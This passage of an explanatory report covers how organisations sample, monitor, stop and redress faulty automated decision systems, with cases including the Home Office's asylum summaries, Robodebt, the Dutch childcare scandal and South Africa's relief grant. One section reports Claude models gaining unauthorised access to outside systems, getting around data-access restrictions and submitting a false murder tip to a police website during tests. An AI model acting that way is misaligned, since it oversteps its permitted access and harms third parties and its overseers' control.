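It then has to weight the groups by size when it combines the results. Suppose it makes 9,000 decisions about citizens and 1,000 about foreign residents, and checks 300 of each. It finds three errors among the citizens (1%) and 30 among the foreign residents (10%). Adding the samples together gives 33 errors in 600 cases, or 5.5%. But the estimated number of wrong decisions is 90 + 100 = 190 in 10,000, or 1.9%.

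Decisions for and against people need separate samples. If the benefits office picked 300 of its 9,800 automated decisions at random, it would get only about 12 decisions to stop payments, too few to measure a 25% error rate with any precision.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Britain's Home Office has sampled the output of an AI tool that it still uses in asylum cases. The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises the asylum interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it based its findings on ministers' letters and answers to MPs, and replies to freedom of information requests.

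In its pilot, the Home Office removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Between April and July 2026, its experts checked another 203 summaries. That was about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases processed in that period, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 203, 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). The experts also examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30 of them.

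The relationship between the two stages is unclear. Open Rights Group puts the failure rates at 22% and 15%, and the second figure matches 30 failures out of all 203 summaries. If the second stage was a stricter re-examination of doubtful cases, 15% may be the better estimate. If the 30 were failures that the first stage had missed, the total would be 75 out of 203, or 37%.

Checking only a small share of the cases matters less than it seems. If 22% of a random sample of 203 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 16% and 28%, and that range would barely change if the Home Office had processed 7 million cases. Even if only 15% of the sample had failed, the true rate would probably be at least 10%, slightly above the pilot's result. But these estimates hold only if the experts chose the summaries at random, and the comparison with the pilot also requires the same definition of a failure.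 The Home Office has published neither the sampling results nor the marking form, as Illingworth notes, so outsiders can't check either condition.

A sample of 203 summaries is too small to compare groups. If it covered ten nationalities equally, there would be about 20 summaries for each, and a failure rate of 22% for one nationality could mean a true rate from about 4% to 40%. The Home Office would need larger samples to find out whether the tool makes more mistakes with some nationalities than with others.

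Checking more summaries would also let the Home Office correct more of them. A sample measures the error rate but doesn't help people whose summaries nobody checked. At an error rate of 15% to 22%, the 70,000 cases would include roughly 10,000 to 15,500 faulty summaries. The Home Office removed faulty summaries during the pilot, but in daily use it relies on caseworkers to notice them.

The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers decide the claims, and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It said it monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office's work, was considering an investigation and had found in 2025 that one tool varied in effectiveness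 and reliability.

A faulty summary does not always lead to a wrong decision, because a caseworker who reads the whole transcript can correct it. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell that it leaves out a threat or an arrest. Illingworth writes that the summary is what the decision-maker actually reads, which is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of it as a navigation aid. The Home Office could measure the effect on decisions by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again from the transcripts alone. It would also have to give two caseworkers some of the same transcripts, with no summary, because people disagree about difficult claims even without software.

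Complaints are unlikely to reveal these errors. The Home Office does not tell claimants when it has used AI to summarise their interview, and they never see the summary. A claimant may spot a wrong fact in a refusal letter but has little chance of tracing it to the AI summary. Caseworkers also use a second AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, to find information about conditions in other countries. Its output gets no comparable check, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the tool had stopped.

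### Searching logs for rare errors

Random samples are unlikely to catch very rare errors. If one decision in 100,000 causes serious harm, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, so the organisation has to search all its records for signs of such cases. The AI company Anthropic did this in 2026 with transcripts of its Claude models. Most of the transcripts came from tests, but an agency would face similar problems in its own logs.

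In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic had used an AI agent to select the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agent missed some. Staff discovered this in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first searched for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that matched.

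This larger search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. The known incidents are also likely to be easier to find than unknown ones, since an earlier search had already found three of them. Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much either, because even if all 300 transcripts in a sample were clean, up to 1% of the roughly 472 million discarded, or 4.7 million, could still contain something the search had missed.

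An organisation can estimate how much it has missed by running two searches that work differently. Suppose one finds 40 faulty cases and the other finds 30, with 24 in both. The second search has then found 24 of the first search's 40 cases, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all faulty cases, the total is:

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

Together, the searches have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 of an estimated 50 cases, so about four are still missing. The estimate is too low if the same kinds of cases are hard for both searches to find, so the searches should use different clues. For example, one could look for unusual entries in the wage records and the other for words such as "wrong employer" in notes of phone calls.

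### A false tip to the police

Anthropic later extended its search to less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on access to data. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) explains that most of these cases came from the review that began in July. Anthropic had first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier ones, then for milder ones in tests where Claude had deliberately been given internet access.

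In one case, finding and reporting an error took 81 days. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

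The police did not know about the false tip from Anthropic's Claude until they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Because the tip never reached them, it did not waste an investigator's time, but nobody in the police had reason to complain either. Who had sent the tip and why could be learned only from Anthropic's transcripts.

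Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the government agencies involved. It suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. The software blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the software still needs testing on others. Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such actions occurred. In October it was still searching a larger set of transcripts, including those from its own everyday use of Claude.

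### A monitoring routine for a small office

A small organisation can combine all three sources without a statistician. Suppose an office makes 2,000 automated decisions a month, 200 of them against the applicant. It could use the following routine:

1. For every decision, the office keeps the date, the data, the result and the version of the software. If it later finds a fault, it can then tell which decisions the fault could have affected.
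2. Staff record the cause of every complaint and appeal, including those made by phone. When two have the same cause, someone searches the logs for other cases with the same pattern.
3. Each month, the office randomly picks 25 decisions against applicants and 25 in their favour. An employee who did not help to design the system decides them again, using the law and evidence from the applicant, before looking at the software's result.
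4. The office compares the number of decisions and the share against applicants with earlier months. It does this separately for any group that local advisers consider at risk, and it checks that the dates in the data still cover the expected period.
5. It agrees in advance how many errors in the monthly sample will lead to a pause, and who will order it.

At 25 minutes each, the 50 checks take about 21 hours a month. Finding no errors in the first 25 decisions against applicants shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 11%. After a year without errors, the office has checked 300 of these decisions and the limit is about 1%, but only if the software, the law and the data have not changed. It is therefore worth checking 100 decisions of each kind in the first month and after every major change, because finding no errors in 100 decisions lowers the limit to 3% straight away.

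Three or more errors among the 25 decisions against applicants would be a sensible trigger for a pause. With a true error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance about once in 500 months. If a fault suddenly made 20% of these decisions wrong, the monthly sample would contain at least three errors about nine times in ten. Smaller faults take longer to find. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the sample has only a 40% chance of including one. The office should therefore trace the cause of every error it finds, because the software has probably made the same mistake in similar cases.

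## Stopping a system and correcting its past decisions

An error limit only helps if someone has the authority to stop the system when errors exceed it. In Michigan, the agency's director could switch off the automatic fraud findings, but the head of collections could not halt collection of even one disputed debt. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of its child benefit scheme. An organisation should authorise one named person and a deputy to pause the system without the consent of the team that built it.

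How much evidence that person needs depends on the fault. If lawyers conclude that the rule is unlawful, every decision under it is suspect, so waiting for an error rate is pointless. If the fault is in the data or the model, many decisions are still right, and the organisation can apply a limit it set beforehand, such as three errors among 25 sampled decisions.

A pause also doesn't have to stop all the work. The benefits office can keep running its software and keep paying the people it flags while staff check their cases. This costs money when a flag is right, but the office can usually recover an overpayment later, whereas a family that misses a rent payment may lose its home. HMRC's restarted scheme works much like this.

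### How long the earlier cases took

The table splits each delay into the time before and the time after the organisation recognised the fault. Some of the recognition times are uncertain, so some entries are bounds rather than exact figures.

| System | First wrong decisions | Fault recognised | Detection delay | Stopped | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | 2015 | September 2019 | about 4 years | November 2019 | about 2 months |
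| Australian benefit cancellations | April 2022 | September 2023 | 17 months | July 2024 | almost 10 months |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | from October 2013 | by August 2015 | at most 22 months | August 2015 | unknown |
| Starbucks's stock counts | from September 2025 | by February 2026 | at most 5 months | May 2026 | at least 3 months |
| HMRC's child benefit suspensions | August 2025 | mid-October 2025 | about 10 weeks | end of October 2025 | about 2 weeks |

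The two-month figure for Robodebt understates the delay because it is measured from the Solicitor-General's advice. The government took 15 months to stop the scheme after the law firm's draft advice of August 2018.

The number of days taken to stop a system is also a poor measure of the harm done in the meantime. HMRC stopped within about two weeks, but in one of those weeks it opened 5,240 enquiries, 22% of the whole rollout. If these were typical, about 3,100 concerned eligible people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations over 27 months, or about 36 a month. If they were spread evenly, roughly 350 came after lawyers had noticed the problem. A system that makes decisions faster therefore needs to be stopped sooner, and the person in charge should know how many decisions it makes in a day.

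### Legal duties to stop

Public bodies may do only what the law allows, and this long-standing rule is often the strongest constraint on them. Robodebt's income averaging ended because it broke this rule, but only after two people had sued.

National data protection authorities have a more direct power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They can ban an organisation from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A ban applies only if the authority orders it, so an organisation that hides its errors well may never face one.

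Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone using a high-risk AI system to suspend it if they have reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The original start date was August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases to December 2027, so an organisation has to check which date applies to its system. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover the averaging used in Robodebt, one of the most harmful systems on record.

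In April 2025, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

### How outside pressure ends a system

If an organisation does not stop using a system voluntarily, the people affected have to force it to. Johnson and colleagues reconstructed the timelines of 40 such campaigns and found that they tend to pass through six phases, which they call discovery (someone notices the harm), diagnosis (critics gather evidence about how the system works), dissemination (they publicise the evidence), dialogue (they confront the owner), decision (the owner or a court decides) and death (the system shuts down). Campaigns often return to an earlier phase, for example when an owner rejects the evidence and the critics have to find more.

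Arkansas introduced an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid would receive, and many people with chronic disabilities lost hours they depended on. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to human assessment. Nobody in the state government could explain why that recipient's hours had fallen. Officials resisted. The case took three years, and RUGS ended only after a state court invalidated it.

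Other owners abandoned their systems within hours of someone discovering the harm. Johnson and colleagues link the difference to how much the public knows and can find out about the algorithm, how visible the criticism is, how the owner built and marketed the system, and what regulation applies. Owners can also delay abandonment by ignoring or discrediting critics.

The cases in the earlier sections fit this explanation. Pupils in England all received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020 and could compare them with their teachers' estimates, and the government dropped the model on 17 August. The Australians who lost benefits unlawfully each learned of the loss separately, and none of them could see that a decision was missing.

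The study can't show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases. They also suspect that some owners had undisclosed reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

### South Africa's relief grant

Even a court order may not stop a system. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to help the poorest people through the pandemic, and has kept extending it. It pays R370 a month, about US$23. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that people have to apply online and that software checks their bank accounts and government databases for income.

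The bank check doesn't distinguish income from other deposits, so someone who borrows money, or receives it on behalf of a neighbour, appears to have an income. Regulations passed in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the software's decision final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022. Gaffley attributes this to the new application process, but the regulations also governed who was eligible, so the fall does not measure how many people the software wrongly refused.

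The think tank Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023 and won in January 2025. The North Gauteng High Court's judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), held several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid. According to IEJ's own account, *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court found the online-only system irrational and the bank and database checks unlawful. It also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

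The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends an order, and the monthly bank checks continued. About 15 million people are on the system. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the lawyer for the social development department defended the checks, saying that replacing the software with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the data corrected.

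The applicants' figures cast doubt on that remedy. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants told the court the databases had an error rate of 33% and 99% of appeals failed. If a third of the refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical of those refused, a proper re-examination would overturn about a third of the refusals appealed. An appeal body that overturns 1% may be consulting the same databases and repeating their errors.

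The warning of paralysis is more persuasive, but it assumes that employees would have to decide every case. If a check takes 15 minutes (an assumed figure) and an employee works 150 hours a month, checking 15 million people every month would take 25,000 employees. But about 8.5 million of them receive the grant and have no refusal to dispute. If a tenth of the other 6.5 million disputed a refusal each month, about 1,100 employees could examine their bank statements, which would be expensive but would hardly cause paralysis.

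The Treasury told the court that the relief the applicants wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, compared with the roughly R38 billion the grant now pays out. That estimate is for a larger grant paid to more people, so it does not show the cost of correcting the checks alone. The government could correct them without raising the grant, though it would then have to pay everyone it had wrongly refused.

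The judges reserved their decision, and *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government was still waiting for it on 25 November 2026. That was 22 months after the High Court's order. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The government has finished work on a permanent replacement, but the Treasury insisted on holding it back until the judgment.

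### Repair or abandon

Auditors tend to favour repairing a faulty system over abandoning it. The National Audit Office thought HMRC should not give up on travel data, and Australia's Ombudsman asked for cancellations to be made lawful rather than ended. They argue that the purpose is legitimate, the fault is now known, and the process the software replaced also had faults. HMRC accordingly restarted its scheme on a small scale.

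Critics reply that some systems should not exist even if they are accurate. Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab want governments to ask whether a system is acceptable before asking how to improve it. Johnson and colleagues make the same distinction and mention predictive policing and criminal sentencing as uses that scholars consider beyond repair. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this kind of objection to Smart Check.

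An organisation can tell which kind of objection it faces by imagining that the system made no errors. Most of HMRC's critics would then have few objections left. An opponent of police facial recognition would be more worried, because a more accurate system is better at identifying people at a protest.

Some systems also fail because of technical flaws that no adjustment can fix. Robodebt could not be repaired as long as it used annual pay. It might have worked with payslips for each fortnight, but the department had wanted to avoid collecting them.

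Repairing a system and abandoning it both have weaknesses. An owner who repairs a system usually also decides what counts as repaired, and each trial version affects real people. Abandoning the system returns its cases to people who may do no better, such as Amsterdam's caseworkers or England's teachers.

Auditors and critics are also partly answering different questions. The law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives, so when it supports repairing a system, it is not judging whether the government should run one, which is for elected politicians to decide. If they want the system, the organisation should have to show that the rule is lawful and test the repaired version on new cases before restarting it.

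### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the amount later. According to *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), the tax authority selected possibly fraudulent applications from 2013 to 2019 with a self-learning risk model that used nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately selected families with a migration background. An official then examined the applications with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that this official received no explanation of the score, and so had little basis for the examination beyond the fact that the application had been flagged.

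The repayment demands that followed caused most of the harm. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost, the authority could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parents have receipts for €9,800. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit by 2%, so the parents would owe €180, but under the all-or-nothing rule they owed the full €9,000.

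Officials, not the model, set these demands, based on a reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, supported until October 2019. The authority also investigated whole groups, such as all the clients of one childminding agency. A perfectly fair risk model would have changed who received the demands, but they would have been just as harsh.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards one such group and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

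By then families had fallen into debt and bankruptcy. Frimpong, citing Amnesty International, attributes more than 1,600 removals of children from their homes to the consequences. It is hard to know how many of those children would otherwise have stayed, because some families had other problems. The government still runs measures for these young people. A letter to Parliament in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) acknowledges that one state intervention came on top of another.

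### Seven years of redress and an €11 billion budget

Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of redress. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a report she signed, gives the official figures for the end of 2025.

| Dutch redress scheme | 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after assessment | about €40,400 |
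| Children who had received a payment | 115,368 |
| Objections filed | 19,903 |
| Objections settled | 11,200 |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 1,889 |
| Budget, 2020 to 2028 | €11.3 billion |

The budget was €11.6 billion until the government returned money it had not spent in 2025. In March 2026, the government told MPs that it did not expect to need more than €11.6 billion, according to answers reproduced on berthub.eu. Awards to parents after assessment total about €1.8 billion, less than a sixth of the budget. The rest has to cover staff, debts, further damages, and payments to children and former partners.

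A victim receives 25% of the disputed amount as compensation for material damage, plus €500 for every half-year from the first bad news to the decision on the claim. For the parents in the example, this is €2,250 and, after ten years, €10,000. Adding the disputed €9,000 brings the total to €21,250, but they receive €30,000 because that is the scheme's minimum. About 61% of the assessed victims were awarded no more than the minimum.

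Decisions about redress can also be wrong. The agency first gave each parent a quick check and then, unless the parent declined, a full assessment that included the parent's own account. Of the roughly 34,500 people who continued after failing the quick check, about 14,740 (43%) were later recognised as victims, and they made up a third of all recognised victims. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the quick check, and some of them were probably victims too. The agency also fully or partly accepted 37% of the objections it formally decided.

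The agency may also have compensated parents who were not victims, but this is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The agency had treated some parents as victims partly because it could not show that the tax authority had written to them before cancelling their benefit. Auditors have since found the authority's log of letters to be reliable. Palmen rejected NRC's conclusion in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that the log shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to repeat the assessments, because the government had promised recognised victims that they could keep their money.

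Her objection to NRC's figure is sound, but she has no figure of her own. The agency could get an estimate without breaking its promise by inviting a random sample of parents to a second assessment that would not affect their compensation.

Compensation for further damage, such as lost income or illness, is taking longest. The ministry expects about 26,000 claims. The committee that used to assess each parent's actual losses would have needed another 10 to 20 years, so the government now directs parents to faster routes with standard amounts. One route, run by a foundation, had paid an average of €72,937, compared with about €26,000 from the committee, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen. The government attributed the gap to differences in which parents applied and in how each route established what had caused the damage. Even if so, two parents with the same losses could still have received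 very different sums.

The government's own route opened in December 2025, and 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) says it has sped up. But by early July, only about 75 parents had signed a settlement through it. In September, Palmen told Parliament that the target of offering every eligible parent a settlement by the end of 2027 was under pressure, according to a follow-up letter in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government does not expect to meet the target, and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

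The cost to the state may still rise. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for damage suffered by the children of one victim. Three members of Parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), questioned the government about the ruling on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### What remains after the switch-off

Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) call such after-effects *The Algorithmic Imprint*. They studied the 2020 A-level grading in Bangladesh, one of more than 160 countries where pupils take these British exams, and interviewed 47 people over more than a year. They found that dropping the algorithm did not undo its effects on pupils, teachers and parents. England's results had a similar imprint, because teachers had written the replacement grades as inputs to the model. Interviews can show what kinds of effects last,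 but not how common they are.

Frimpong divides "AI debris" into six types. After the software is stopped, an organisation may have lost the public's trust, left nobody responsible for the failure, or lost the staff who knew how to decide without the software. Its records may still contain the software's wrong labels, its staff may keep following procedures designed around the software, and the people it harmed may still be in debt or without a home.

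Wrong labels are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the benefits office scrapped its rule but left the label "undeclared earnings" in 100 people's files. Two years later, a housing department that reads those files could refuse them a flat, and a new fraud model could learn from the labels. In the Netherlands, the authority wrongly accused people of intent or gross negligence over other benefits, and therefore refused to let them repay in affordable instalments or settle their debts. About 4,800 of them have received money because of this.

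Frimpong's evidence is uneven. Official investigations and payment records document the Dutch scandal. The other example is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it penalised women's applications. Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows whether the tool had a lasting effect on the company's hiring.

The paper includes a practical checklist for shutting a system down. The organisation preserves the record of what the system decided, reviews what went wrong, repairs the harm, gives people a way to challenge the result, and names someone who remains responsible after the withdrawal. It must also keep evidence of each step for an auditor. Frimpong expects organisations to adopt the checklist only if regulators or purchasing contracts require it. This seems realistic, because most of what a thorough review finds will reflect badly on the people who commissioned it.

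### Re-deciding the old cases

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's December 2025 report shows that redress can fail even with fewer than 1,000 people to repay. By 1 December, the Australian employment department had reviewed all 964 cases, recommended immediate compensation of about A$1,440 each for 651 people, and paid 604 of them.

The other 313 had to make their own case, and only 54 of them had sent further information for a second review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair and unreasonable because people had to go to great lengths to retrieve old records, even though the department had made the error. Almost a quarter of the 964 people had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

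The Dutch scheme went to the other extreme by paying at least €30,000, which spares many victims from proving their losses. That is generous to someone who lost €500, and it makes a wrongly accepted claim expensive. An organisation can avoid much of this conflict between demanding proof and overpaying by separating repayment from compensation for further losses. Its own files usually show whether it made an unlawful or unsupported decision and how much money it took, so it can repay that sum without asking for evidence. It needs evidence from the person only for further losses, such as a bank's penalty fees.

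The benefits office could re-decide its 400 stopped payments as follows:

1. It preserves the data and software version behind each decision, and suspends any collection or penalty that is still running.
2. It lists everyone the fault could have affected, including those who never appealed, and tells other departments that received the results.
3. Staff decide each case again from the law and the evidence. If the office cannot prove that the person earned too much, it reverses the stop.
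4. It repays the money with interest, without requiring an application, and removes the wrong label from the file.
5. It explains the error in plain language and helps people claim for further losses before it decides on them.
6. Someone from outside the team checks a random sample of the new decisions, both repayments and refusals.

The list in the second step can easily be too narrow. The 964 Australians lost their payments under one section of the law, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman also mentions concerns about cancellations under another. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that more than 300,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. If that figure is right, the department's first redress scheme covered fewer than one in 300 of the people it owed a new decision.

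## Working out what undetected errors cost

Each month that a fault goes unnoticed adds to the decisions an organisation must later reopen. A short formula gives the approximate cost:

cost = *N* × *T* × (*e* × *h* + *r*)

*N* is the number of decisions a month, *T* is the detection delay in months and *e* is the error rate across all decisions. The average harm from a wrong decision, such as bank charges or hours on the phone, is *h*, and the cost of re-examining one decision is *r*. The harm doesn't include the refund, because an office that returns £300 it wrongly withheld is only paying what it already owed.

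Only wrong decisions cause harm, but *r* applies to every decision, because after a rollback nobody knows which ones were wrong. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and 2% are wrong, its staff have to re-examine 10,000 files to find each month's 200 errors. If each error causes £500 of harm and each file costs £30 to re-examine, the average cost per decision is £10 in harm and £30 in re-examination.

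| Detection delay | Harm | Re-examination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £100,000 | £300,000 | £400,000 |
| 6 months | £600,000 | £1.8 million | £2.4 million |
| 24 months | £2.4 million | £7.2 million | £9.6 million |

Re-examination makes up three-quarters of the total, so good records can save a lot of money. If staff can tell from the logs that the fault could have affected only 1,000 of each month's decisions, they can leave the other 9,000 closed, and the monthly cost falls from £400,000 to £130,000. If the office keeps the system running after recognising the fault, *T* has to include that time too.

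### What a monthly check is worth

Checking 150 random decisions a month at £30 each costs £4,500. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

An office that catches the fault after one month instead of 24 saves £9.2 million, enough to pay for the monthly checks for about 170 years. The checks would therefore be worthwhile even if such a fault occurred only once a century.

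The 95% figure assumes reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, it falls to 78%. If they apply the same mistaken policy as the software, as Michigan's staff did, it falls to zero. The calculation also assumes errors occur at an even rate over time. A fault that starts by affecting 0.2% of decisions has only a 26% chance of appearing in the first month's sample. The benefits office's late December wages would cause errors only in January.

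Finally, a single error has to be enough to prompt an inquiry. If a manager treats single errors as slips and investigates only after three in the same month, the chance of an inquiry in any given month is 58%, and the average wait rises from just over one month to 1.7 months. At £400,000 a month, the extra delay costs about £270,000.

### Robodebt's accounts

Australian courts and the royal commission have published enough figures to compare this formula with Robodebt. According to *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021), the government planned in May 2015 to spend A$240 million and save A$1.7 billion net over five years. In late 2016 it announced a larger package that would cost about A$606 million and save A$4.35 billion. The commission put the total intended savings at A$4.7 billion, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

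The scheme saved A$406 million, about 9% of that, and cost A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back. The prime minister read out these totals when the commission reported in July 2023, according to the Department of Social Services' transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The table's debt and recovery figures come from Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement. The refund figures come from Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

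| Item | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Intended savings | A$4.7 billion | Forecast |
| Debts claimed unlawfully | at least A$1.763 billion | Claims, later cancelled |
| Money recovered on these debts | A$751 million | Taken from about 381,000 people |
| Refunds | A$746 million | Returned to them |
| Costs counted by the commission | A$971 million | Mainly administration |
| Savings achieved | A$406 million | Offset against the costs |
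| 2020 settlement | A$112 million | Compensation and legal costs |
| 2025 settlement | up to A$548.5 million | A$475 million for compensation, the rest for legal and administrative costs |

These amounts cannot be added into one total. The refunds returned money the government had recovered, so they are not a further loss to it. The A$971 million almost certainly excludes the refunds, because including them would leave only A$225 million for everything else, less than the government had planned to spend in 2015 alone. It probably includes the 2020 settlement, because *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* covers the class action in its chapter on economic costs.

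On that reading, Robodebt had a net cost of A$565 million by 2023, and the 2025 settlement raises this to about A$1.1 billion. The government will have spent almost A$4 for every dollar it saved. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. If the figure was calculated this way, it counts money the government had no right to claim as a loss and leaves out most of the cost of running the scheme.

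### The settlements of 2020 and 2025

The class action that led to both settlements began in November 2019. By the time a judge approved the 2020 settlement in June 2021, the government had already refunded A$707.9 million, so the claims were largely for interest on that money. The judge doubted that claims for distress would succeed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) gives these details and calls the affair "a huge waste of public money". After A$8.4 million in legal costs, about A$104 million remained for some 394,000 people, or roughly A$260 each. Another 202,000 members of the class action received nothing because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

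The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers did not have. Two members of the class action applied in 2024 to appeal the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay more, without admitting liability. The new settlement covers a claim that officials committed misfeasance in public office, meaning that they knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

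The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 and awarded A$35 million to Omni Bridgeway, the company that had financed the appeal. This was about half the A$71 million it had asked for. About A$440 million remains for roughly 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about A$3,500 each. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that Omni Bridgeway has challenged the reduction. If it wins the full amount, the average falls by about A$290.

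Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750, depending on the person's debt and losses. Claimants who choose an assessment can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and up to A$50,000 for injury, including psychiatric illness. Paying everyone the highest fixed amount would use only half the money, so the average payment depends heavily on the assessments. Any money left over goes back to the government.

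According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, the administrators expected to make the fixed payments between October and March 2027. They did not expect to start paying individual awards until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The payments, which compensate victims for unlawful benefit debts, are tax-free. A law Parliament passed in September also keeps them from reducing the victims' current benefits, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

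### Robodebt in the formula

The Australian Government's response to the commission gives the number of reviews in each phase of Robodebt, which total 1,149,190. About 470,000 debts were based wholly or partly on averaging, according to iTnews' *Govt to pay back $721m wrongly raised through robodebt*. If each review led to at most one such debt, *e* was about 41%. Compensation from the two settlements totals about A$543 million, or A$1,150 per averaged debt, which is a rough value for *h*. The product *e* × *h* is about A$470 per review.

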